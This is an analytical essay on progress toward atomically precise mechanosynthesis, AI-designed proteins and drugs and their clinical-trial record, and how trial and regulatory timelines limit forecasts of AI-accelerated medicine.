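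1. Hydrogen covers the chip and keeps it unreactive. Voltage pulses knock off two hydrogen atoms at chosen places, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. A higher voltage removes the iodine cap from a tool molecule, away from the building site.
3. The researchers line up the tool with the two prepared atoms and set the voltage to zero, so that only movement can drive the reaction.
4. They bring the chip closer and pull it back, going 0.05 nanometres further each time and taking an image in between, until the image changes.
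5. According to their simulations, one of the carbon atoms bonds to a silicon atom during the approach. As the chip retreats, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the pair tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom as well.
6. They move the chip to an unused molecule and take an image of the result.

The team then built up a pattern of eight carbon atoms, one pair at a time.

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
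|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second pair, beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Third pair, extending one of them to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Fourth pair, extending the other | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the whole pattern without a mistake. The team also arranged nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in an X. The single pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K. No chain was longer than four atoms.

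The team calculated that the carbon–germanium bond, which has to break, is about 1% stronger than the carbon–silicon bond, which has to hold, so bond strengths alone would not have predicted this success. A fuller simulation of the whole movement ends with the carbon on the chip. But the difference between the two bond strengths is smaller than the usual error in such calculations, so it took an experiment to show that the tool releases the carbon more than nine times in ten.

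### Taking atoms away

Barrera and colleagues had already used the same kind of tool to remove single hydrogen atoms at zero voltage, succeeding in 27 of 28 trials. Such tools could therefore, in principle, replace the voltage pulses in the first step.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the carbon tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen layer or the prepared sites. Only 107 of 197 attempts (54%) left a carbon pair behind. In many of the others, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The team then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pit of about ten atoms. In one case a stray silicon atom ended up on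 the surface, and the team found and removed it.

*Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication*, a conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, mentions both adding and removing silicon atoms, but the full paper describes only removing them. The company treats the underlying data as proprietary, so outsiders will have to repeat the experiments to check the results.

A tool that failed 1.8% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing a record of 163 successes in 163 attempts. Drexler wanted no more than one error in 100 million placements for his smallest assembler. Showing that a tool is that reliable would take about 300 million attempts without a failure, or 570 years for a single microscope making one attempt a minute.

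### Which objections survive

Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections have held up poorly. The tool holds its two carbon atoms as a unit, needs no extra fingers to guide them, and usually releases them in the right place. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a newsletter about preserving people at low temperatures, concludes that both problems were matters of design in these limited systems. The newsletter's readers have an obvious interest in molecular repair, but the experiments support this conclusion.

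CBN has shown that a tool can release carbon onto silicon, but this doesn't settle the dispute about diamond. In the simulations that titotal criticised, the tool had to leave its pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, where the competing bonds are different.

Smalley's better objection was that only a few reactions would work reliably. The list is still short, but it is growing. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (Ma, 2026) describes placing carbon pairs with a hydrogen atom at one end, in either of two orientations, and building structures with up to eight such groups. *Additive Mechanosynthesis of C2H Moieties on Si(100):H Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Rohe, 2026) adds pairs with two hydrogen atoms to the list.

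In 2008 Freitas and Merkle proposed a set of nine tools that could, in theory, build diamond and more of the same tools. The three main ones remove hydrogen, add hydrogen and place carbon pairs. The tools for removing hydrogen and placing carbon pairs now have working counterparts on silicon.

Moriarty's doubts about other materials now look stronger. He had warned that the atoms on many surfaces rearrange themselves. When Blue and colleagues removed single atoms from bare silicon, the neighbouring atoms sometimes formed new bonds and shifted sideways. Carbon placement was also much less reliable on bare silicon than on the hydrogen-covered surface with prepared sites.

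The experiments barely test Jones's concerns, because nothing they produced has moving parts that could rub, stick or heat up. They also took place at very low temperatures. By Drexler's formula, an arm's jitter grows with the square root of the temperature, so it is about a ninth of its room-temperature level at 4 K and about half at 77 K. The silicon tool's perfect score at 77 K is therefore the more encouraging result, although warmth causes problems besides jitter, such as loose atoms wandering across the surface.

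Freitas and Merkle list the remaining work in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. CBN has now removed hydrogen, placed carbon pairs and carried out several reactions in a row at one spot. All three are on the list, where diamond is the preferred surface. The list also includes three-dimensional diamond parts, arrays of tools that work side by side, grippers that pick up finished parts and fit them together, and a detailed design for a motor, none of which CBN has reported.

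### From 18 atoms to a cubic micrometre

A 93% success rate is excellent for a new kind of chemistry but far too low for manufacturing. If each step works 93% of the time and no one corrects errors, a sequence of 100 steps will succeed about once in 1,400 tries.

Repair helps a great deal. An operator can check each step with the microscope and see a failure before going on. If the operator could undo and retry nine in ten failed steps, a 100-step structure would come out right nearly half the time, but a 1,000-step structure would come out right only about once in 1,800 tries. Large structures need either much better tools as well as repair, or designs that still work with some atoms out of place.

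Speed is a bigger obstacle. A cubic micrometre of diamond, about the volume of a bacterium, contains some 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms. The papers don't give a working speed, but if one tool placed two atoms every minute, it would need about 170,000 years to place them all, whereas a bacterium can copy itself in 20 minutes.

This gap could be closed by making each tool faster or by using more tools. At the million operations a second that Drexler expected, and one atom per operation, a single tool would finish the cube in about two days. That speed is 30 million times the assumed two atoms a minute, and today's instrument couldn't come close to it because it stops to take an image after every approach. At the assumed rate, 62 million tools working continuously could make the cube in a day.

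Nobody can build 62 million of these microscopes, so the proposals depend on machines that make more machines. CBN's tools don't do this. Each tool is a single molecule that is used up once it gives up its carbon, and the researchers then move on to a fresh one. Chemists can make these molecules by the trillion in ordinary flasks, but the machinery that positions them is scarce.

Some products need only a few precisely placed atoms. Ma's chemical groups are the main ingredient of the T centre, a defect in silicon that could store and transmit information in a quantum computer. If a device needs only a handful of these defects in exact positions, a slow tool may be good enough to make it, and sales of the device could pay for better instruments long before anyone makes diamond in bulk.

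### Proteins and DNA

Discussing the carbon experiments under gene-h's post *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon* (2026), a commenter using the name of co-author Jeremy Barton called the supply of manipulators the next question. The commenter suggested either using the new technique to build manipulators that copy themselves or starting with cruder ones made from proteins or DNA.

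DNA is the easier of the two to design with, because strands stick together wherever their sequences match. In 2006 Paul Rothemund mixed one long strand from a virus with about 200 short ones, which folded it into planned shapes about 100 nanometres across. A single drop held billions of copies. Other groups have since added movement and copying. In 2018 Enzo Kopperger and colleagues described a 25-nanometre DNA arm that an electric field could turn within milliseconds. In 2017 a team at New York University made patterns of DNA tiles that doubled with each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, giving over seven million copies after 24 cycles. The process copied only the arrangement of the tiles, which the researchers had to supply ready-made.

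CBN's method lacks this strength, but DNA is less precise. The attachment points on Rothemund's sheets are about six nanometres apart, 40 times the length of a bond in diamond, and the material bends easily. So although a DNA arm can bring two molecules together, it can't reliably choose between neighbouring atoms.

Proteins can hold atoms much more precisely, as enzymes do, but are harder to design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and small changes to the chain can spoil that shape. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose language models can do much of the work of designing proteins. GPT-6.2 used reasoning and ordinary computer code to plan the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to five human proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped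 choose candidates, and a partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them.

Thirty-five of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the overall rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though the two sets of targets only partly overlapped. GPT-6 did far better when it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies that already bound their targets, with 128 of 182 new versions (70%) still binding.

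A success rate of 11% for designed proteins is more useful than 93% on silicon, because a failed protein can be discarded, while a failed carbon placement damages the structure that the next step has to build on. At 11%, testing about 40 designs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and a laboratory can test all 40 at once. If a machine needed 20 new joints between proteins, the designer could test candidates for all 20 in the same week.

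Binding to a target is far from doing mechanical work. Onava's tests didn't establish that the proteins were stable or that they bound only to their targets, and a machine part must also be stiff and move in the right way. Proteins mostly work in water, which would immediately destroy CBN's reactive carbon pairs. A protein machine could be useful in itself, for example in medicine. But using one to build diamond would require a way to move from water to an environment where the carbon pairs survive, and none of these results shows how to do that.

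### A timetable with its assumptions showing

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a method for estimating how soon AI could produce a technology like molecular nanotechnology. The forecaster defines the technology concretely, states what the AI can do, and estimates how long that AI would need. The only public example Epoch could name was Damon Binder's study of solar power built by abundant robot labour, which found that such a system could double within weeks.

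A suitable target for nanotechnology is an array of tools that builds diamond parts, including every part of another such array. We assume a million AIs, each as good as the best human experts and thinking 100 times as fast. They can run laboratories through robots and order any equipment, but machining and chemical synthesis take as long as they do today.

| Task | What more thinking shortens | What still has to wait |
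|---|---|---|
| New tool molecules | Simulating and choosing candidates | Making them and testing them on a surface |
| Running the microscope | Reading images, choosing the next move, spotting errors | Cooling, scanning and the approach itself |
| Three-dimensional parts | Planning an order of steps that avoids rearrangements | Finding out which predictions were wrong |
| Arrays of tools | Design of the positioning machinery | Building each new instrument |
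| Self-copying | Reducing the number of different parts | Making one complete copy and testing it |

Part of the second row is already happening. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates individual molecules. An AI operator can work without breaks, and the same program could run a thousand microscopes.

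To turn the table into a date, we can assume that the work takes five generations of instruments, each needed to build the next. We can also assume that each generation takes a year to build and then needs 90 rounds of experiments, with each round taking two days and depending on the last. Each generation would then take 18 months, and all five would take seven and a half years, even if the thinking took no time. Better simulations might cut the 90 rounds to 15, but the total would still be nearly five and a half years because building the instruments takes up most of it. The total would fall to 20 months only if the AIs could also build each instrument in three months.

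The inputs are guesses, but they show that a forecast of a year or two, such as Cotra's, has to assume few generations of instruments, each built quickly and with few surprises. With more microscopes, a lab could test more ideas at once in each round, but it would still have to wait between rounds. A superintelligence might find a route with two generations instead of five, which would save more time than any increase in thinking speed.

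The history of CBN offers a little evidence about which stages of the work take longest. A company scientist's biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* traces the work to a predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, which the scientist joined in 2008. The same site's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* reports that the field's journal articles stopped in 2011 and were replaced by patents until the first paper on the new tool molecules in 2025. Hydrogen removal followed that December and the carbon chains the next May, with the same tool molecule and type of microscope. Publication dates are a poor record of when the work was done, and a lack of money may have slowed it as much as a lack of ideas. Still, the company and its predecessor took at least 17 years to publish a working instrument, and five more months to publish their first carbon structures.

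## Medicines designed with AI: the record in clinical trials

AI-designed drugs have been in clinical trials since 2020. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved none of them, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a survey by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI. The FDA may approve one in March 2027, though people in the industry dispute how much AI contributed to that drug.

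### Why most drug candidates fail

Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials aim to confirm that it works in large groups. The American industry group BIO and its partners calculated how many drug candidates passed each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Share that moved on |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 29% |
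| Phase 3 | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 91% |

Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 7.9%, or about one candidate in 13. If every candidate passed phase 1 and the other rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 15%. If every candidate passed phase 2 instead, it would rise to 27%.

In a 2022 review, the pharmaceutical scientist Duxin Sun and colleagues attributed 40–50% of clinical trial failures to drugs not working well enough and about 30% to side effects. A drug can block the protein it was designed to block and still not help patients if that protein doesn't drive their disease.

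Better tools have not made drug research cheaper. In 2012 Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Over the same period, chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, but productivity has not returned to anything like its 1950s level.

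Scannell and colleagues suggested several causes, including more cautious regulators and the need for new drugs to improve on cheap old ones that already work. In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley put more weight on another cause, that tests in cells and animals poorly predict how people will respond.

Suppose a laboratory scores N candidates and takes the best one into trials. If the scores and the true benefits both follow bell curves, with correlation r between them, the chosen drug's expected benefit is

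r × m(N)

Here m(N) is the expected top score among N candidates, measured in standard deviations above the average. It is about 2.5 for 100 candidates, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. With r = 0.4, the best of 100 candidates has an expected benefit of 1.0. Scoring 1,000 candidates raises that to 1.3, and raising r to 0.5 while scoring only 100 raises it almost as much. Scannell and Bosley similarly calculated that a rise of 0.1 in the correlation could help as much as scoring ten or even 100 times more candidates.

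They also explained why the tests might have become less useful over time. Infected mice are a good guide to whether an antibiotic will work in people, and researchers used them to find many antibiotics decades ago. The diseases that remain, such as Alzheimer's, often lack a test that good. An AI that only designs molecules faster would increase N, but it would probably have to increase r to change the success rate much.

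### Targets, molecules and old drugs

"AI-designed" can describe at least three kinds of work. An AI may choose the target, usually a protein that a drug should block or activate. It may design a molecule that acts on a known target. Or it may suggest a new use for an existing drug.

AI has already helped find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI searched a computer-built map of the medical literature for drugs that might treat Covid-19, and picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib. In a British trial with 8,156 hospital patients, 12% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who didn't. The FDA approved this use in 2022. Baricitinib had already passed safety trials for arthritis, so this success doesn't show that AI can design a safe new molecule.

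### Success rates from small numbers

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), a Boston Consulting Group analysis, reports the best-known success rates. Of the 24 AI-derived candidates that had finished phase 1, 21 (88%) had succeeded, as had four of the ten that had finished phase 2.

Chance is unlikely to explain the phase 1 result. If the true success rate were the industry's usual 52%, a group of 24 candidates would do this well less than once in 1,000 tries. But the candidates were not a representative sample of all drugs. They came from companies that specialise in AI, and some were old drugs or acted on familiar targets, which makes unexpected problems less likely. The phase 2 result is much less certain. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, so AI might have made no difference or might have doubled the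 success rate.

A newer count, presented at a cancer conference in 2026, covers 117 "AI-enabled" candidates from 63 companies. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that by December 2025, 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. A drug can complete a trial and fail it, and many of the others were still being tested, so these figures are not success rates.

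The newer count has fewer completed phase 2 programmes than the older one, so the two must have used different definitions. Another tracker lists over 173 candidates in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. Jayatunga and colleagues had already counted 67, so part of that growth probably reflects different definitions too.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI was used both to find the target and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used one program to pick out TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, as the target, and another to generate the molecule.

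In a phase 2 trial at 22 Chinese hospitals, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Existing drugs mostly slow the loss of lung function, so a real improvement would be remarkable.

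But the result is very uncertain, because each group had about 18 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the highest dose runs from 11 to 186 millilitres. If the placebo average was about as uncertain, the 119-millilitre gap between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 124 millilitres, so it could be due to chance. Only 67% of the high-dose group completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, which is approved for the disease and can itself affect the liver.

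Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in its phase 3 trial. The trial will follow 320 patients in China for 52 weeks, so full results cannot arrive before late 2027. A rival, Generate:Biomedicines, had begun a phase 3 trial nine months earlier, although Insilico calls its own the world's first for a drug from generative AI. Generate's drug, an AI-engineered antibody for severe asthma, blocks the same target as an approved drug.

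*ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports a year-long Bristol Myers Squibb trial of admilparant, another new drug for the same lung disease, in about 1,255 patients. The lower dose significantly improved lung function compared with placebo, but twice that dose did not. Given that result, it is not very reassuring that rentosertib looked best at its highest dose in a much smaller trial.

### Zasocitinib

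The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Psoriasis is a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin, and zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on immune signals. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that nearly 3,000 people took part in the phase 3 trials behind Takeda's application.

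In a separate phase 3 trial, Takeda compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the gap to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it keeps the protein blocked (*Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026).

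Zasocitinib, which some news reports called an AI-designed pill, was designed mainly with a physics-based method called free energy perturbation. The companies Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began the work around 2016. In this method, a computer simulates gradually turning one molecule into another, once in water and once inside the target protein, and adds up the energy changes. The difference between the two totals estimates how much more or less tightly the second molecule would bind, which helps chemists decide which molecules are worth making. A gain of 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes binding about ten times as tight at body temperature. Machine learning played a smaller part in the design, and Schrödinger's chief executive has warned against treating AI "like pixie dust".

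AI didn't find the target either. People born with a less active form of TYK2 are less likely to get psoriasis, which suggested that a drug that made TYK2 less active would help. Genetic evidence like this comes from people rather than mice. The geneticist Eric Minikel and colleagues calculated in 2024 that drugs with genetic support for their targets were 2.6 times as likely as other drugs to get from phase 1 to the market. Better information can evidently improve the choice of target, so some of the industry's failures are avoidable.

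### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, the company that Demis Hassabis founded to build on AlphaFold, has the most money in the field but no results from patients. Hassabis had aimed to have its drugs in trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the target to the end of that year. On 17 November the company raised $5 billion. According to Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, this and its $2.1 billion round in May were the two largest biotechnology investments this year. In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good laboratory results and said its first drugs were still on their way to trials.

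The delay reflects badly on the forecasts, but it's weak evidence about the drugs. The company was founded in 2021, and the median AI drug company in the 2026 count took 6.5 years from its founding to its first phase 1 trial. Its software has improved. In February, Isomorphic Labs reported that the software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how drug molecules fit into proteins. That should help chemists find molecules that bind well to a protein, but it doesn't show whether binding to that protein will make a patient better.

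### The failures

Companies have abandoned nearly as many AI-derived drugs as they are still developing. IntuitionLabs describes most of the best-known cases.

| Drug and company | Disease | AI's or software's main role | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Missed the criteria of its phase 1 trial |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Target | Safe in 91 adults, but did not relieve itching or inflammation |
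| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Target | A marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen |
| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | New use | Early benefit did not last in longer follow-up |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Molecule | Two deaths linked to the drug in phase 1 |
| EXS21546, Exscientia | Solid tumours | Molecule | Exscientia doubted that any dose would be both safe and effective |

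DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. Exscientia finished the early research in less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years, which is good evidence that software can speed up the search for a molecule. Sumitomo abandoned the drug two years after it entered trials, so the time saved did not help patients.

BenevolentAI had done well with baricitinib, but its own eczema drug failed. Its AI had proposed the target, and the drug was safe enough to test properly, but patients got no better. The company then announced up to 180 redundancies. Verge's drug failed in a similar way. Scannell's explanation would predict such failures, since both targets looked promising before anyone tested the drugs in patients.

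REC-994 shows why rentosertib's early results may not hold up. In REC-994's phase 2 trial, lesions shrank in half of the patients on the high dose and in 28% of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 after longer-term results failed to confirm the benefit. The company had once aimed to have 100 drugs in trials within ten years, but about a decade later it had four, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*.

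Recursion has had better results with REC-4881, an old Takeda drug that its AI matched to an inherited disease in which hundreds of growths form in the bowel. The growths shrank by a median of 43% within 13 weeks. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that most patients still had fewer or smaller growths 12 weeks after stopping the drug. But the 43% figure comes from only 12 patients, and the trial had no placebo group.

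### Better molecules for uncertain targets

Zasocitinib is the clearest evidence that drug design has room to improve. It blocks the same protein as deucravacitinib, but when Takeda tested the two side by side, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 2.6 times as many patients. Deucravacitinib, an approved drug from a major company, was therefore well below the best that chemistry allowed. Although zasocitinib was designed mostly with physics simulations, the result is still relevant to superintelligence, which could run the same simulations and probably better ones.

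AI probably also speeds up drug design, although the figures come from the companies that sell the technology. Insilico says it typically reaches a molecule ready for development in 13 months, compared with about four and a half years by traditional methods.

There is no comparable evidence that AI chooses better targets. Derek Lowe, a chemist at Novartis who writes about the industry, argues that most drug programmes fail because of poorly chosen targets or unexpected toxicity, and that AI has solved neither problem. Rentosertib is the best test so far, because its target was new. Even so, its trial alone will provide little evidence, since about four in ten ordinary drugs fail in phase 3.

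The trial results so far also come from drugs designed with older AI. Insilico had chosen rentosertib's molecule by early 2021, well before today's general-purpose models existed. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic has since reported that Claude Fable 5, working largely by itself, produced promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. No drug from such a model has had time to finish phase 2. The failures so far are good evidence against the claims companies made around 2020, but much weaker evidence about what a 2026 model could do.

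If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate from 29% to 58%, about 20 completed programmes would probably be enough to show it. Detecting a rise from 29% to 40% would take about 140. Either test would need a list of AI-designed drugs finalised before the results came in, and no regulator keeps one.

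## How long a cure takes to reach everyone who needs it

A drug that works still has to pass its trials, factories have to make enough of it, and health services have to get it to patients. Some of the longest delays in medical history came after a remedy existed, but forecasts about AI and medicine are mostly about finding drugs.

### The forecasts and their conditions

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of human progress in biology in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. This AI has to do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out.

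Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and many of the discoveries could have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because many experiments have to be done one after another.

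His forecast for cancer exceeds a century of progress at the current pace. He estimates that death rates are falling by about 2% a year and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%.

Demis Hassabis has been at least as optimistic. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he believes that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks, and that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. By 2026 he had lengthened that estimate to 10 to 20 years.

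In August 2026, Amodei admitted that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", according to Transformer, a news site about AI. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, finds AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry. Both men were talking about existing AI, so their remarks don't contradict a forecast about much stronger AI.

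### Thirteen and a half years

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues, then at Eli Lilly, published typical durations for each stage of drug development. The second column of figures below shows the durations if everything before human trials went ten times faster. The third also shortens the trials and the review, by amounts that are guesses.

| Stage | Typical years | Faster discovery only | Faster trials too |
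|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Review and launch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 8.55 | 3.55 |

If discovery were ten times faster, a drug would reach patients in about 8.6 years, only 1.6 times faster. Even with instant discovery, it would still take eight years. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses the same logic in a general model, where AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are.

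Amodei's forecast could come true without every drug arriving ten times sooner, because AI could also develop many more drugs at the same time. But how long each drug takes determines how many finish in time. If each takes 8.6 years, only drugs started in the first year and a half after powerful AI arrives will reach patients within ten years, and none will within five. If each takes 3.6 years, drugs started in roughly the first six years can reach patients within ten.

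### What could shorten the trials

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, close to the eight years in the table. He blames part of that time on rules that assume most drugs barely work. AI could change this in several ways.

Drugs might fail less often. At the recent success rate of 7.9%, ten candidates for a disease have a 56% chance of producing at least one approved drug. At 40%, the chance would be over 99%. Each trial would still take as long, but a higher success rate saves years when researchers have to learn from one attempt before starting the next. In the typical timeline, a drug that fails at the end of phase 2 has already spent four years in trials.

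Drugs might also have larger effects. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. A trial that needs 800 patients, recruits 20 a month and follows each one for a year takes 52 months. With twice the effect, it would need 200 patients and take 22 months. With four times the effect, it would need 50 patients and take 14 and a half months. However large the effect, the trial would take at least 12 months because of the follow-up.

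A trial that small could easily miss a dangerous side effect. If none of 50 patients has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect up to about 6% of people. To be equally confident that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 patients with no cases. Missing a side effect matters most for vaccines and drugs against ageing, because healthy people would take them.

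An early marker could replace some of the follow-up. Trials of HIV drugs measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting for patients to fall ill. But a drug can improve a marker and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted sudden death. When researchers tested two of the drugs in about 1,500 patients, 63 died on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

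Simulation might replace other tests. Amodei suggests using AI to choose doses more accurately and to predict toxicity, which could reduce the number of animal species tested. Records of earlier patients could also replace part of a trial's placebo group. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept such methods, so that approving them doesn't cause another delay.

### Why a better drug can still have a slow trial

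Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster, thinks Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, she says he predicts that trials will take one year. In the interview she is criticising, the interviewer, Patel, supposed a year, and Amodei said only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". But his 2024 essay did mention a delay of about one year from start to finish for a drug, so her criticism still applies to him.

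Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the results predict human responses unusually well. About 84% of phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

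A much more effective drug could be tested in a smaller or shorter trial. Suppose 2% of the comparison group break a bone each year. A trial would need roughly 14,500 patient-years of follow-up to detect a drug that prevents 30% of those fractures, but about 1,000 to detect one that prevents 80%. It is less clear whether a bone drug could prevent that many, because many fractures result from falls, which it wouldn't stop.

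A trial can end sooner when a drug has a large effect, but it can still take years. In a trial of lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection, none of the 2,134 young women in South Africa and Uganda who received it became infected. The researchers stopped the comparison early because the result was so clear, but almost three years had still passed between the start of the trial in August 2021 and the announcement in June 2024.

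Teslo also argues that slow trials influence which drugs companies try to develop. Regulators often approve drugs for blood cancers based on early markers, and a 2015 study she cites found that these cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The study estimated that reaching the market a year sooner raises investment by 7–23%. If AI makes drug design cheap but trials stay as slow as they are now, investment may go mainly to diseases whose treatments show results quickly.

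She also argues that AI learns about drugs mostly from data on cells and animals, and that better predictions will require more data from human trials. She would therefore speed up small early trials, as Australia does by letting most of them start once an ethics committee approves. Industry leaders told her that trial sites in Australia can start about twice as fast as in the United States.

A reader replied at Asimov Press that the slowness of today's trials is not very relevant if AI has already made a century of scientific progress, perhaps including better simulations or lab-grown organs. That is a fair criticism of any argument that holds technology fixed. But the reader doesn't explain how the AI would get the human data to build those simulations in the first few years, and Amodei's whole forecast covers only 5 to 10 years.

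### Two days to design a vaccine

COVID-19 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what happens when design takes almost no time. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine in one second would have brought the authorisation forward by only two days.

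The rest of the process was still several times faster than usual. Governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for each of the main trials. The design was quick because researchers had spent years studying the proteins of related coronaviruses.

Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the vaccines in about two months. Moderna's volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the trial's main analysis counted only infections that began at least two weeks after the second, so no case could count until six weeks after the first dose. To approve the vaccines in two months, regulators would probably have had to rely on antibody levels and early safety data.

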